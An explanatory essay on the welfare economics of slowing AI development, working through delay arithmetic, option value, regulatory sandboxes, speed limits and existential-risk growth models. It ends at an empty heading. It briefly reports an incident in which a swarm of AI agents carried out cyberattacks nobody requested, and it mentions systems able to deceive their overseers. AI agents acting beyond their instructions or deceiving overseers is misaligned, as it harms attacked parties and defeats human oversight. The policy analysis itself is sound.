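# Does slowing AI development, or making it costlier, for safety raise social welfare?

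## What delay and safety costs are, and how their welfare effect is judged

Making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer usually takes time or resources. If a developer tests a model for three extra months, users get it three months later, and if it moves half its engineers from new features to security, it ships fewer features. Companies sometimes accept these losses voluntarily, and governments can impose them by law. Welfare economics is the study of whether policies leave people better off overall. By its standard, extra care is worthwhile if the harm it prevents outweighs the benefits that are delayed or lost. Almost all such work on AI is theoretical. Economists build a model and choose numbers for it, and the answer often changes a lot when the numbers do.

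In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most capable AI systems signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the means of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They wanted the option of a slowdown, not an immediate one, because their employers believed they could be close to automating AI research, and capabilities might then outrun anyone's ability to control them. In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called for an actual slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of agents (AI programs that act on their own) from the developer OpenAI had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He proposed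 outside evaluators working inside each company (the White House Accord on Super Intelligence later took up similar steps), then common limits among companies in democracies, then coordination with authoritarian governments. The main objection is that a company or country that slows down alone may let someone less careful take the lead. The July signatories acknowledge this in their statement, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described growing agreement in the industry that a slowdown may be needed, though no single lab could risk slowing down by itself.

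### Delay, safety cost and restriction

People use "slowing AI down" for several different acts, and the acts have different costs.

A *delay* moves a system's arrival to a later date without changing the system. For example, in his follow-up essay of November 2026, Amodei suggested a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop an even more advanced one, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Such a wait would also postpone the benefits of the more advanced model for everyone who would have received them.

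A *safety cost* is the money, computing power, performance or time that a developer gives up to make a system safer. Many writers call it a "safety tax" or "alignment tax". *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) defines it, following Christiano, as the extra cost of deploying a system that shares human values, compared with an equivalent system that does not. In the paper's model, each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety, and one parameter sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When the parameter is high, a developer gives up a lot of performance for a safe system, but its value can also be close to zero or negative. The paper's example is the self-driving car, which few people would buy unless it were both capable and safe, so demand from buyers funds much of the safety.

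That definition includes time, so delay and safety costs overlap. Three months of extra testing are both a delay and a safety cost. An electricity shortage that holds up a training run for three months is only a delay, and it doesn't make anyone safer unless someone uses the time well.

A *restriction on who may develop*, such as a licence or an export control, is a different kind of measure because it can shut out some developers without changing the speed or precautions of the rest. Amodei wants such restrictions alongside his slowdown, including limits on the advanced chips and chipmaking equipment that go to China, as The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Much of the suspicion about slowing AI concerns restrictions. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) cites critics who warn that government intervention could mainly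 protect incumbent firms and their profits. This warning applies less to a waiting period that binds every company equally, though such a delay can become an unintended restriction if large firms survive a wait that bankrupts small ones.

Real proposals mix delay and safety costs. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, proposes that regulators make each company devote a minimum share of its computing power to safety work and adjust the share as measured capabilities change. Auditors would check the allocation, and companies would have to publish nearly everything they produced with it, which would remove most of the temptation to use it for a competitive edge. Formally, the rule imposes a safety cost, but it also slows development. If progress were proportional to the remaining computing power (a strong assumption), a company that gave up a quarter of its computing power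 would need 16 months for work that used to take 12.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, deliberately defines slowing down broadly. Her definition includes a general fall in the speed of progress, a shift of effort from riskier work to other work, and a halt to particular kinds of system until there is strong confidence in their safety. This breadth suits her aim of stopping people from dismissing all these options at once. It is too broad for a welfare calculation, because a general fall in funding postpones medical software along with everything else, while a halt to one dangerous category postpones that category.

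*Racing* means developing AI at or near full speed because a rival might otherwise get ahead. *Pacing* means developing it more slowly than possible so that safety work can keep up. Amodei says pacing allows training and technical progress to continue, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

### What "better off" means

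*Social welfare* is the total well-being by which a policy is judged, added up across people and dates under a stated rule. Suppose a delay makes an AI-designed cancer drug arrive a year late. Patients who are ill now may die without it, while people born in 2100 will hardly notice, so the verdict on the delay depends on how much weight the rule gives each group. Amodei mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

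Economists compare firms' choices with those of a *planner*, an imagined decision-maker who maximises social welfare. If a profitable model behaves strangely in its final tests, its developer considers how releasing it would affect the company, while the planner considers how it would affect everybody.

The gap between those two questions is often an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one who decides. When a criminal uses an AI model to break into a hospital's records, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss. Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, include an externality in their model of two competing firms. In the model, a disaster affects the firms only by permanently ending both firms' profits, so they ignore the public's losses when making decisions. Fudenberg and Koh add that slowing down would be easier to sustain if firms did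 count social losses.

Safety can also be a *public good*, something that one person can use without leaving less for others and that nobody can be prevented from using. One example is a published method for catching a model that deceives its testers, which any number of developers can use. A lower chance of global disaster is also a public good. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, a disaster harms every developer, whoever caused it, so one developer's spending on safety protects its competitors for free.

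Externalities and public goods are both reasons to expect a market to provide less safety than the planner would choose. But any particular added cost may still fail to raise welfare, because AI markets have several defects at once, and correcting one while the others remain can lower welfare (the theorem of the second best).

The last element is *discounting*, which means giving later benefits less weight than earlier ones. At a discount rate, r, of 3 percent a year, an AI tutor that will be worth $100 million to its pupils next year counts as about $97 million today. The higher r is, the more a delay reduces the present value of a benefit.

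### Hazard, and two ways of being in danger

*State risk* is danger that accrues for as long as a technology of a given level exists. For example, a model that can find holes in software is useful to attackers for as long as they have access to it. *Transition risk*, which some papers call "step hazard", is danger that comes from moving to a more advanced technology, such as the first training run to produce a system capable of deceiving its overseers. A pause avoids new transitions, but it does not by itself reduce the danger that existing systems already pose.

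To add up danger over time, economists use the *hazard*: the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not yet happened. Let S be the chance of having survived so far and h the hazard. In each short interval S shrinks by h times S, the same rule that governs radioactive decay, and the solution is S = exp(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, the sum of h over the whole period. The probability of catastrophe is what remains:

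P = 1 − exp(−H)

A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and P of about 11 percent. Adding up the monthly hazards would give 12 percent, which is slightly too high because a catastrophe of this kind can happen only once. Over ten years, adding them up would give an impossible 120 percent, compared with 70 percent from the formula.

Fudenberg and Koh use this formula to describe the danger of a pause. In their model, a safety threshold represents the state of safety research or institutional preparedness. It rises at a steady rate g, slower than the full speed of AI development. The hazard is zero while the most capable system is at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and may grow with the distance. A leader that stops at a distance D above the threshold must wait D/g for safety to catch up, and the hazard continues throughout. For example, if the leader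 is six months of full-speed development above the threshold, safety advances at half that speed, and the hazard is a flat 1 percent a month (illustrative numbers), the pause lasts a year and carries the 11 percent risk just computed. With continued racing, the gap would never close and the hazard would continue indefinitely.

### A break-even test for delay

A very simple model shows how these pieces fit together. Suppose someone can choose the date T at which to launch a powerful AI system. The launch ends in catastrophe with probability p(T) and succeeds with probability 1 − p(T). Success is worth V and failure is worth nothing. Discounted to today, the launch is worth

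W(T) = exp(−rT) × (1 − p(T)) × V

Waiting a little longer has two effects. Discounting shrinks the expected prize at rate r, which costs r(1 − p)V a year. Meanwhile the risk may fall, and each percentage point of fall adds a hundredth of V. Delay therefore pays when

yearly fall in p > r(1 − p)

If p is 20 percent and r is 3 percent, the right-hand side is 0.03 × 0.80 = 0.024, so p must fall by 2.4 percentage points a year. Comparing a launch today with one next year gives the same figure without calculus. A launch today has an expected value of 0.80V. A launch next year needs a success chance of 82.4 percent to match it, since 0.824 / 1.03 = 0.80, so p must fall to 17.6 percent.

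V cancels out of the condition because a larger prize raises the loss from waiting and the loss from failure in the same proportion. At least in this model, then, expecting enormous benefits from AI is not enough on its own to justify haste.

Treating failure as worth nothing is generous to the launch, however. It says that a catastrophe merely forfeits the gains from AI and leaves the world as it was. Suppose instead that it also destroys existing welfare, and that this too is worth V. The launch now adds V with probability 1 − p and removes V with probability p, for an expected gain of (1 − 2p)V. At a 20 percent risk that is 0.60V. Next year's launch has to offer 0.618V, which requires p to be 19.1 percent. The required fall has dropped to 0.9 points a year. In general the condition becomes

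yearly fall in p > r(1/2 − p)

The required yearly fall in risk is smaller because each percentage point of risk removed now saves twice as much, and because delay postpones a smaller expected gain. The table gives the required fall, in percentage points, for other values.

| Risk at launch (p) | Only the gains at stake, r = 1% | Only the gains at stake, r = 3% | Existing welfare also at stake, r = 1% | Existing welfare also at stake, r = 3% |
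|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.95 | 2.85 | 0.45 | 1.35 |
| 20% | 0.80 | 2.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| 40% | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

A higher initial risk, p, makes delay easier to justify. If r is 3 percent and only the gains are at stake, a full year's delay cannot raise welfare when p is below about 2.9 percent, because even removing the risk entirely would not make up for the wait.

The more the existing world is worth relative to the gains from AI, the less the risk has to fall to justify waiting. If the existing world is worth k times V, the required fall is r(1/(1 + k) − p), which is zero when k = 4 and the risk is 20 percent. Above that level of risk, launching is worse than never launching, and waiting is right even if nobody learns anything. Common Dreams reported that Representative Greg Casar, who wants more than a delay, told his followers after Amodei's second essay that "we must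 ban AI too powerful for humans to control". By this arithmetic, a permanent ban requires a stronger assumption than a delay does, because p must stay above 1/(1 + k) however long developers wait.

Safety costs fit the same framework. A precaution that uses up 5 percent of V without changing the launch date is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success enough to compensate. When only the gains are at stake, cutting p from 20 to 15 percent would justify giving up as much as 5.9 percent of V. A year's delay at a 3 percent discount rate loses about 2.9 percent of V, so a developer that can get the same reduction in risk by giving up less than that, in money or performance, should prefer to do so and launch on time.

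The test can also be applied to the proposals of 2026, using a guess for p. If the risk is 20 percent, r is 3 percent and only the gains are at stake, a 90-day wait that delayed the launch by the full 90 days would have to lower p by about 0.6 of a percentage point. Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" spent on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. A two-year delay would have to lower p from 20 percent to about 15.1 percent. Halving the risk would be more than enough. A reduction of two or three points would not be enough unless existing welfare is also at stake, in which case two points would be just enough.

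The result then depends on how fast p falls, and there is no reason to think that it falls at a constant rate. Amodei objected to calls for a pause in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time, as the models of that year were too weak to show the faults that matter. He thinks current models are worth studying and that a pause of the same length would achieve far more now. Grace lists a related objection to early slowing, that safety work may go best just before someone builds the dangerous system. If so, a year of delay that comes too early loses r(1 − p)V and barely lowers p.

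Two of the test's assumptions favour waiting. The first is that the world is otherwise safe during the wait. If another danger had a 1 percent chance a year of destroying everything, and a successful launch would end that danger, the 1 percent would be added to r and the required fall in the first example would rise from 2.4 points to 3.2. The second is that one decision-maker controls T. If a company's rival will launch a similar system on schedule, the company controls only its own launch date, and the risk to the world also depends on how careful the rival is.

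## The case for slowing: uncounted harms and time to learn

The break-even test takes the yearly fall in risk as given. Risk can fall during a delay partly because people learn more about the technology while they can still decide not to launch it. A slowdown can also raise welfare because firms ignore part of the harm they cause and so launch too early. Both arguments would apply even with only one AI developer in the world.

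### What waiting is worth

Suppose a country could put an AI tutor in all its schools this year. If the tutor works as hoped, the country gains $10 billion a year. There is a 20 percent chance that it damages pupils' learning, causing a net loss of $30 billion a year. The country counts gains and losses over two years, without discounting. By the end of the first year, everyone will know which case is true.

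If schools adopt the tutor now and cannot go back, the expected value is 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 60 = $4 billion, so an ordinary cost-benefit test would approve it. But if the country waits a year and adopts the tutor only if it proves harmless, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 = $8 billion. Waiting gives up $2 billion of expected benefit in the first year and avoids $6 billion of expected loss in the second. Economists call the gain from keeping a choice open until information arrives *option value*.

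Irreversibility is what makes waiting the better choice here. If schools could drop the tutor as soon as the harm was clear, adopting now would be worth 0.8 × 20 − 0.2 × 30 = $10 billion, which beats waiting. More generally, let s be the share of schools that adopt in the first year and η the fraction of those that cannot go back. The expected value in billions is

8 + (2 − 6η)s

The 8 is the expected second-year gain from using the tutor everywhere if it is harmless. Early adopters add 2s in the first year, but there is a 20 percent chance that the tutor is harmful, in which case a share ηs of all schools must keep it for another year. Every school should adopt at once if η is below one third, and none should if it is above.

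### Adopting sector by sector

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this logic to a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one whose productivity grows faster. The new technology may turn out to have widespread harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, every sector using the new technology causes damage in proportion to that technology's productivity, and a fraction η of these sectors cannot return to the old one. Their example of irreversibility is ChatGPT in secondary schools, which might be impossible to remove even after it had clearly harmed learning.

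Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is, and let λ be the rate at which it would then arrive. Each year without a disaster is good news, and Bayes' rule gives

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

If μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 5 percent a year, μ falls to about 8 percent after 20 quiet years and 3 percent after 40.

The planner puts the new technology into a sector when the extra output this year exceeds the expected loss from a disaster:

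αQ_N − Q_O > μλη × [Q_O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)]

Here Q_O and Q_N are the productivity of the old and new technologies, g_O and g_N are their growth rates, and ρ is the discount rate. The number α measures how well the new technology suits the sector, and δ measures the damage it would do there in a disaster. The product μλ is the hazard of a disaster, which starts at 1 percent a year in the example above. The bracket is the present value of a stuck sector's loss, which is the output it could have produced with the old technology plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

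Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in δ. As μ falls and the new technology improves, the condition for adoption holds first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage. If every sector adopted at once and a disaster followed, a fraction η of the whole economy would be stuck with the new technology.

In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) set the discount rate at 4 percent and assume that the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and that both technologies start equally productive. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that adopt the new technology cannot return to the old one. Acemoglu and Lensman set the starting value of μ at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to cover lesser misuses as well. With these numbers, the adoption condition gives the following percentages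 of sectors that should use the new technology, provided no disaster has happened.

| Years from the start | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | under 1 |
| 20 | 3 | 5 |
| 30 | 29 | 14 |
| 40 | 78 | 30 |
| 50 | 100 | 58 |
| 60 | 100 | 100 |

Both paths are convex for most of their length, which means that adoption speeds up. The damage the planner will tolerate is roughly proportional to 1/μ. Since μ shrinks by nearly 5 percent a year, tolerable damage grows by about 5 percent a year, compounded. But if sectors differ in how much they gain from the new technology, and not in how much damage it would do, learning pushes adoption towards a path that starts fast and then slows.

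The slow start also depends heavily on the assumption that the two technologies begin equally productive. The first sectors should adopt the new technology after 18 years. By then, after growing at 2.6 percent a year, it is only about 11 percent more productive than the old one, so the planner has given up little by waiting. If it began 50 percent more productive, then under the same condition about 12 percent of sectors should adopt immediately and the rest within 29 years, rather than the original 43.

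### Why faster growth can call for slower adoption

In the table, the faster-growing technology gets its first users in year 9 instead of year 18, but its adoption falls behind after about 22 years and takes about 16 years longer to reach every sector. Faster growth makes the technology worth adopting sooner, but it also makes a disaster worse, because damage grows with productivity and continues indefinitely in a stuck sector. At a 4 percent discount rate, a loss that starts at $1 a year and grows at 2.6 percent a year has a present value of 1/0.014, or about $71. If the loss grows at 3.8 percent, its present value is $500.

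When the benefits of AI grow almost as fast as discounting shrinks them, a short delay gives up very little of their total value. As their growth rate approaches the discount rate, the optimal level of adoption before a disaster falls to zero.

The present value of the loss jumps sevenfold because the growth rate of 3.8 percent is so close to the discount rate of 4 percent. At a discount rate of 6 percent, the two present values would be about $29 and $45. The result also depends on damage scaling with capability. When Acemoglu and Lensman hold damage constant in an appendix, faster growth favours faster adoption. They consider proportional damage more realistic for AI, since a system that writes better also writes better disinformation. That is plausible for misuse in general, because a more capable tool does more for whoever holds it. The finding also requires damage to exceed the output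 of the sector that causes it. If a disaster would be milder, faster growth again favours faster adoption.

### Why firms move too early, and why one tax is not enough

Firms face the same condition as the planner, except that they replace δ with γ, the smaller damage they would bear themselves. In one example, a disaster in a sector would do damage equal to four times output, and the firm would bear half of it. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, the firm adopts it after about 29 years, while the planner would wait about 40.

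A corrective tax can close the gap. For each sector it equals the expected damage that the firm ignores:

tax = μλη × (δ − γ)Q_N/(ρ − g_N)

The tax on this sector would start at about 71 percent of what the sector could produce with the new technology. If society learns quickly enough (λ above g_N), the tax would fall over time and eventually disappear.

However, a government must know δ and γ for every sector. A single tax for all sectors requires less information, but it cannot change the order in which firms adopt. Suppose AI-written disinformation would do enormous damage to democracy but hardly any to the social media platform that profits from it, while faulty diagnostic software would do less damage overall but cost its hospital more. Any uniform tax low enough for the hospital to adopt the software would also let the platform adopt AI. Acemoglu and Lensman show that one tax can reproduce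 the planner's choices only if the sectors with greater social damage also have greater private damage. When the two rankings are exactly opposite, the best uniform tax prevents every sector from adopting until a certain date, then lets them all adopt.

Their alternative is a *regulatory sandbox*. Sectors with potential damage below a chosen threshold may use the new technology freely, and those above it must wait until a set date. Whenever firms ignore some of the damage, some threshold and date make society better off than no regulation. The government has to know whether a sector is above or below the threshold, but not its exact damage. In general, a sandbox combined with a uniform tax does better than either alone. Amodei's suggested waiting period is similar in that it holds back only one use of a new model.

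### Testing before release

A sandbox in the more usual sense is a trial with a limited number of users. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies such trials when developers and regulators disagree about the danger. A developer can release its product to everyone immediately or test it on a smaller group first. A larger test is more likely to produce information, but each additional user raises that likelihood by less. In a second period, the developer either releases the product widely or withdraws it. Some of the harm falls on non-users, and this harm grows with the number of users. The developer bears little or none of this harm and is more optimistic about it than society is.

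If everyone held the same beliefs, liability for all the harm that occurred would be enough to make the developer act as the planner would. It is not enough when the developer and the regulator disagree about the risk. Suppose a product would earn $10 million and the regulator sees a 10 percent chance that it causes $200 million of harm. The regulator expects $20 million of harm, so it wants the product withheld. The developer puts the chance at 2 percent, expects to pay $4 million in damages, and releases the product.

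A tax that the regulator charges in advance, based on its own estimate, would stop that release but still not produce tests of the right size. More optimistic developers want larger tests because they expect a profitable launch to follow, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic each developer is. If asked, developers would exaggerate their pessimism to lower the tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator cap the number of test users, then approve or withdraw the product. Every developer in the model wants a test at least as large as the cap, so each tests on exactly that number, whatever it believes. This reproduces the planner's choices. If the expected harm is low enough, the regulator allows full release without a test.

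This result depends a good deal on judging welfare by the regulator's beliefs, as the authors do. If the developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the same rule keeps useful products off the market. The authors acknowledge that liability works well where developers know much more than regulators and disagreement is limited.

Companies sometimes limit a release when no law requires it. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026. In their model, though, a developer volunteers for a test only if the harm it expects to bear itself exceeds what it would earn from immediate release, so a firm whose product harms only other people would not volunteer.

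Limited liability weakens the incentive further. Suppose a product would earn $10 million and everyone agrees it has a 2 percent chance of causing $1 billion of harm. The expected harm is $20 million, twice the revenue. But if the developer is liable for at most the $10 million it earned, it expects to pay only $200,000, so it goes ahead. Guerreiro and colleagues find that under such a limit, a tax in advance still leads to the right final decision but makes the preliminary tests too large, while the cap with approval still works.

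Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, is more favourable to liability. In his model of two competing technological paths, making firms pay for harm after it occurs outperforms restricting them in advance in many scenarios. For AI, much depends on whether a developer could pay for the worst harm it might cause.

Tests also lose their value if a release cannot be undone. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, cannot recall the copies. Guerreiro and colleagues treat irreversible release as a case where test results cannot inform a later decision, so the regulator either allows the product or forbids it. The school example is less irreversible, because a trial in a few schools commits only those schools.

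### Learning from use instead of waiting

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the chance that a disaster arrives, and so is discovered, does not depend on how many sectors use the new technology. After 40 years, a planner who had kept it out of every sector would be as confident of its safety as one who had used it everywhere. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this simplification on the grounds that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They also say future work should relax the assumption.

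Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that this conclusion can reverse if regulators learn about harms from real-world adoption, because delay then postpones the knowledge along with the benefits. Faster adoption is then generally better, since harms come to light sooner and people can respond to them. The argument is stronger if adoption is reversible. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of his argument from Economic Policy, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess outside the market.

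In the school example, if only use reveals whether the tutor is harmful, a country that waits a year learns nothing, and adopting the tutor after the wait is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = $2 billion, not $8 billion. The table also includes a first-year trial in a tenth of schools, which is large enough to show whether the tutor is harmful.

| Expected value, $ billion | Schools can go back | Schools cannot go back |
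|---|---|---|
| Adopt everywhere now | 10 | 4 |
| Wait, if time alone reveals the harm | 8 | 8 |
| Wait, if only use reveals the harm | 2 | 2 |
| Trial in a tenth of schools | 8.2 | 7.6 |

If schools can reverse adoption, adopting immediately is best under either kind of learning, as Gans would expect. If they cannot, waiting is best when time alone reveals the harm. When only use reveals it, the trial is far better than either waiting or adopting everywhere, and it should be the smallest that can still give an answer. Gans (2024) made a similar recommendation in *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, calling for more small-scale experiments, not a pause, to find harms while people can still limit them. He therefore disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman most about idle waiting and much less about a gradual rollout.

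Whether we learn more from delay or from use depends on the harm. Specialists can test in a closed laboratory whether a model finds holes in software or helps design a weapon, and releasing it to the public would add danger faster than knowledge. For such harms, delay is a safer way to learn than use, as long as someone does the testing. A laboratory can reveal little about how pupils' study habits or the job market will respond to AI, because that depends on the behaviour of millions of people.

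A short trial would miss harms that appear only at large scale or after years of use, and so would waiting without anyone using the technology. A slow, long rollout is more likely to reveal them in time. Learning by use also fails if the first clear evidence is a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to respond, although smaller accidents may provide some warning.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

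A regulator may not know whether learning from scaling up a technology or learning from the passage of time will matter more, or how much a company already knows. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, look for the policy with the best worst-case outcome. In their model, a company learns in both ways and may know more than the regulator. At each date it chooses how far to scale up the technology, and it cannot scale back down. It is more willing than society to take risks, because it captures a large part of the gains or bears too little of the harm.

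The best policy by this standard is an *adaptive speed limit*. At each point in time, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology if it made the decision itself, using only the information it has, and forbids the company from going further. As evidence arrives, the regulator raises the limit quickly, slowly or not at all. Below the limit, the company pays no tax and can scale as it chooses.

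The proof compares the company's path with the regulator's. If the company knows nothing extra, the regulator cannot do better than its own preferred path, so no policy can guarantee more than the value of that path. The speed limit guarantees at least this much. A company more willing than society to take risks will go slower than the limit only if what it knows, or expects to learn, makes slowing worthwhile. Slowing that is worthwhile even for that company is also worthwhile for society.

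A tax gives no such guarantee. In their earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), the worst case under a simple tax on research is a company that learns nothing for a while and then watches for bad news. As long as none comes, the company stays just optimistic enough to continue, even where a hard cap would have stopped it.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, among the policies with the best worst-case guarantee, the speed limit is the only one that a regulator would never have reason to abandon later. A company therefore gains nothing by changing its behaviour in the hope of looser rules. The result still holds if people can also develop protections against the harm over time, as long as the regulator accounts for this when setting the limit. How much protection a month of delay would provide is a separate, empirical question.

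A worst-case guarantee is a cautious standard, and a regulator who knew how companies learn might do better on average with another rule. An adaptive limit also need not constrain companies while the evidence is reassuring. Koh and Sanguanmoo write that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from scaling them up. They wrote this in June 2026, shortly before the Hugging Face incident. Their theorems do not determine where the limit should be today, who should set it, or how anyone would enforce it.

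## The case against slowing: lost benefits and risks that continue during a delay

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, waiting is safe because the old technology does no harm. Two arguments against slowing AI assume instead that waiting is dangerous too. The first is that if technologies that could end civilisation already exist, slower progress may prolong humanity's exposure to them. The second is that many people now alive will die of diseases that advanced AI might cure.

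### Why standing still can be dangerous

The first argument comes from *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), which studies existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of welfare.

Suppose the world must pass through ten levels of technology before it is safe, and the hazard of catastrophe at each level is 1 percent a year. If each level lasts a year, the cumulative hazard is 0.10 and the chance of catastrophe along the way is about 9.5 percent. If progress is twice as fast, each level lasts six months and the chance falls to about 4.9 percent. If the world stops at the fifth level to be careful, the 1 percent hazard continues, and the chance of catastrophe reaches 63 percent after a century there and 99 percent after five centuries.

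In general, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(A)/v(A) dA

where A is the level of technology, h(A) is the hazard at that level, and v(A) is the speed at which the world passes through it. Going faster through any level reduces H, even if the next level is more dangerous.

People living through such an acceleration might well think it was a mistake. Suppose the annual risk of catastrophe is 0.5 percent at each of the first five levels and 2 percent at each of the last five. Over the next five years, the chance of catastrophe is about 2.5 percent if the world advances one level a year and 6.1 percent if it advances two, because the faster world also goes through the more dangerous levels in that time. After that the faster world is safe, but the slower one still has to go through those levels, which brings its total risk to 11.8 percent. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner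 note that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow technology down.

The argument holds only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed, and slowing down can only postpone it.

### Why richer societies may buy more safety

In the 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect the hazard to fall. New technology raises both potential consumption and the hazard. A planner can lower the hazard by giving up some consumption, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. A poor society gives up little because it needs nearly everything it produces. As it grows richer, it misses the lost consumption less and has more to lose in a catastrophe, so it gives up a growing share of its potential consumption for safety.

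The hazard therefore rises at first and later falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this path an "existential risk Kuznets curve", and it resembles a pattern economists have described for pollution. Whether the hazard falls fast enough for humanity to survive in the long run depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it does, faster growth brings the safer years forward. Faster growth also gives the planner a more valuable future to protect, which justifies stricter precautions today.

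In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustrative simulation, the hazard is now about 0.1 percent a year and starts to fall in about 25 years. Humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise it by about 0.7 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, an extra year at today's hazard would lower it by about 0.07 points. A one-year delay that made an AI catastrophe even one percentage point less likely would far outweigh that loss. However, Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose the 0.1 percent hazard to match a well-known earlier figure. If the hazard were 1 percent a year, an extra year would reduce the chance of survival by roughly ten times as much.

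The simulation also assumes that a planner sets safety policy well. In a 2019 online discussion of an earlier version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman objected that fear of conquest can drive countries to build dangerous technology however rich they are. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly states that the hazard falls unless something, such as a lack of coordination, prevents people from putting more effort into safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

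Another participant in the 2019 discussion asked why many of the graphs covered hundreds of years, when people who discuss AI risk mostly consider the next 20 to 100. If developers build dangerous AI within a few years, there will be little time for rising wealth to make governments more careful.

### When speed itself adds danger

The risk discussed so far is state risk. Transition risk, by contrast, comes from moving to a new level. If each new level brings a fixed chance of catastrophe, the speed of progress does not change the total risk, although stopping permanently avoids the risks of all later levels.

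But transition risk may rise more than proportionally with speed. For example, engineers in a hurry may start a second experiment before they understand the first. In that case, the growth rate with the lowest total risk can be finite, but it stays above zero if there is any state risk. The business newsletter 2PM quotes the newest version of the paper on this case in *Strategy* (2026).

The example in the table has ten levels and a state hazard of 1 percent a year. The transition hazard is 0.25 percent a year at a speed of one level a year, and it quadruples whenever the speed doubles.

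| Levels per year | Cumulative hazard from state risk | Cumulative hazard from transition risk | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2000 | 0.0125 | 19.1% |
| 1 | 0.1000 | 0.0250 | 11.8% |
| 2 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 | 9.5% |
| 4 | 0.0250 | 0.1000 | 11.8% |
| 8 | 0.0125 | 0.2000 | 19.1% |

In this example, a world should speed up if it is moving at one level a year and slow down if it is moving at four. Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate is typically positive and may easily be high, but this does not establish whether AI development is now faster or slower than that rate. 2PM goes much further and concludes that pausing does not reduce danger once danger exists, which is false in this example for any world moving faster than two levels a year.

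Good policy can make faster progress safer in more cases, because a planner who sees faster progress takes stricter precautions. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 model, this works partly because one precaution can cover many experiments. For example, monitoring wastewater for new pathogens protects against leaks from every biology laboratory in the area. Protective equipment lacks this advantage when each laboratory must buy its own, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their model exaggerates the benefit of shared precautions.

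### Does the argument apply to slowing AI alone?

The result applies to technology as a whole and assumes that everything affecting the hazard speeds up or slows down together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this limit, and think that supporting vaccines while discouraging technologies that help people engineer pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research would.

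Suppose an AI system creates a hazard of 1 percent a year from its arrival until a reliable defence is ready in 2036. If the system arrives in 2028, the total risk is about 7.7 percent. If it arrives in 2032, the risk is about 3.9 percent, because work on the defence continued during the delay. But if engineers can only develop the defence by studying the finished system, and always need eight years, the total risk stays at about 7.7 percent despite the delay.

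Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a mathematical example of the first kind. In it, safety policy improves on a fixed schedule however fast technology advances, and a large enough acceleration makes catastrophe certain when survival would otherwise have been possible. Laws and treaties may well follow such a schedule, since faster AI development does not make legislatures work faster.

Slowing AI alone could also prolong other dangers. If AI would soon help doctors detect new diseases or help governments avoid wars, each year of delay would add another year of those risks. The argument therefore depends on whether AI mainly increases or reduces overall risk, and on which safety work continues during the delay. It is strongest against a slowdown that also holds back safety research and protective technology, and much weaker against a delay to one dangerous kind of system. *The Returns to Science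 in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reaches the compatible conclusion that if transformative AI could arrive soon, several years of favouring safety technology over dangerous technology could be quite valuable.

### Lives lost while waiting

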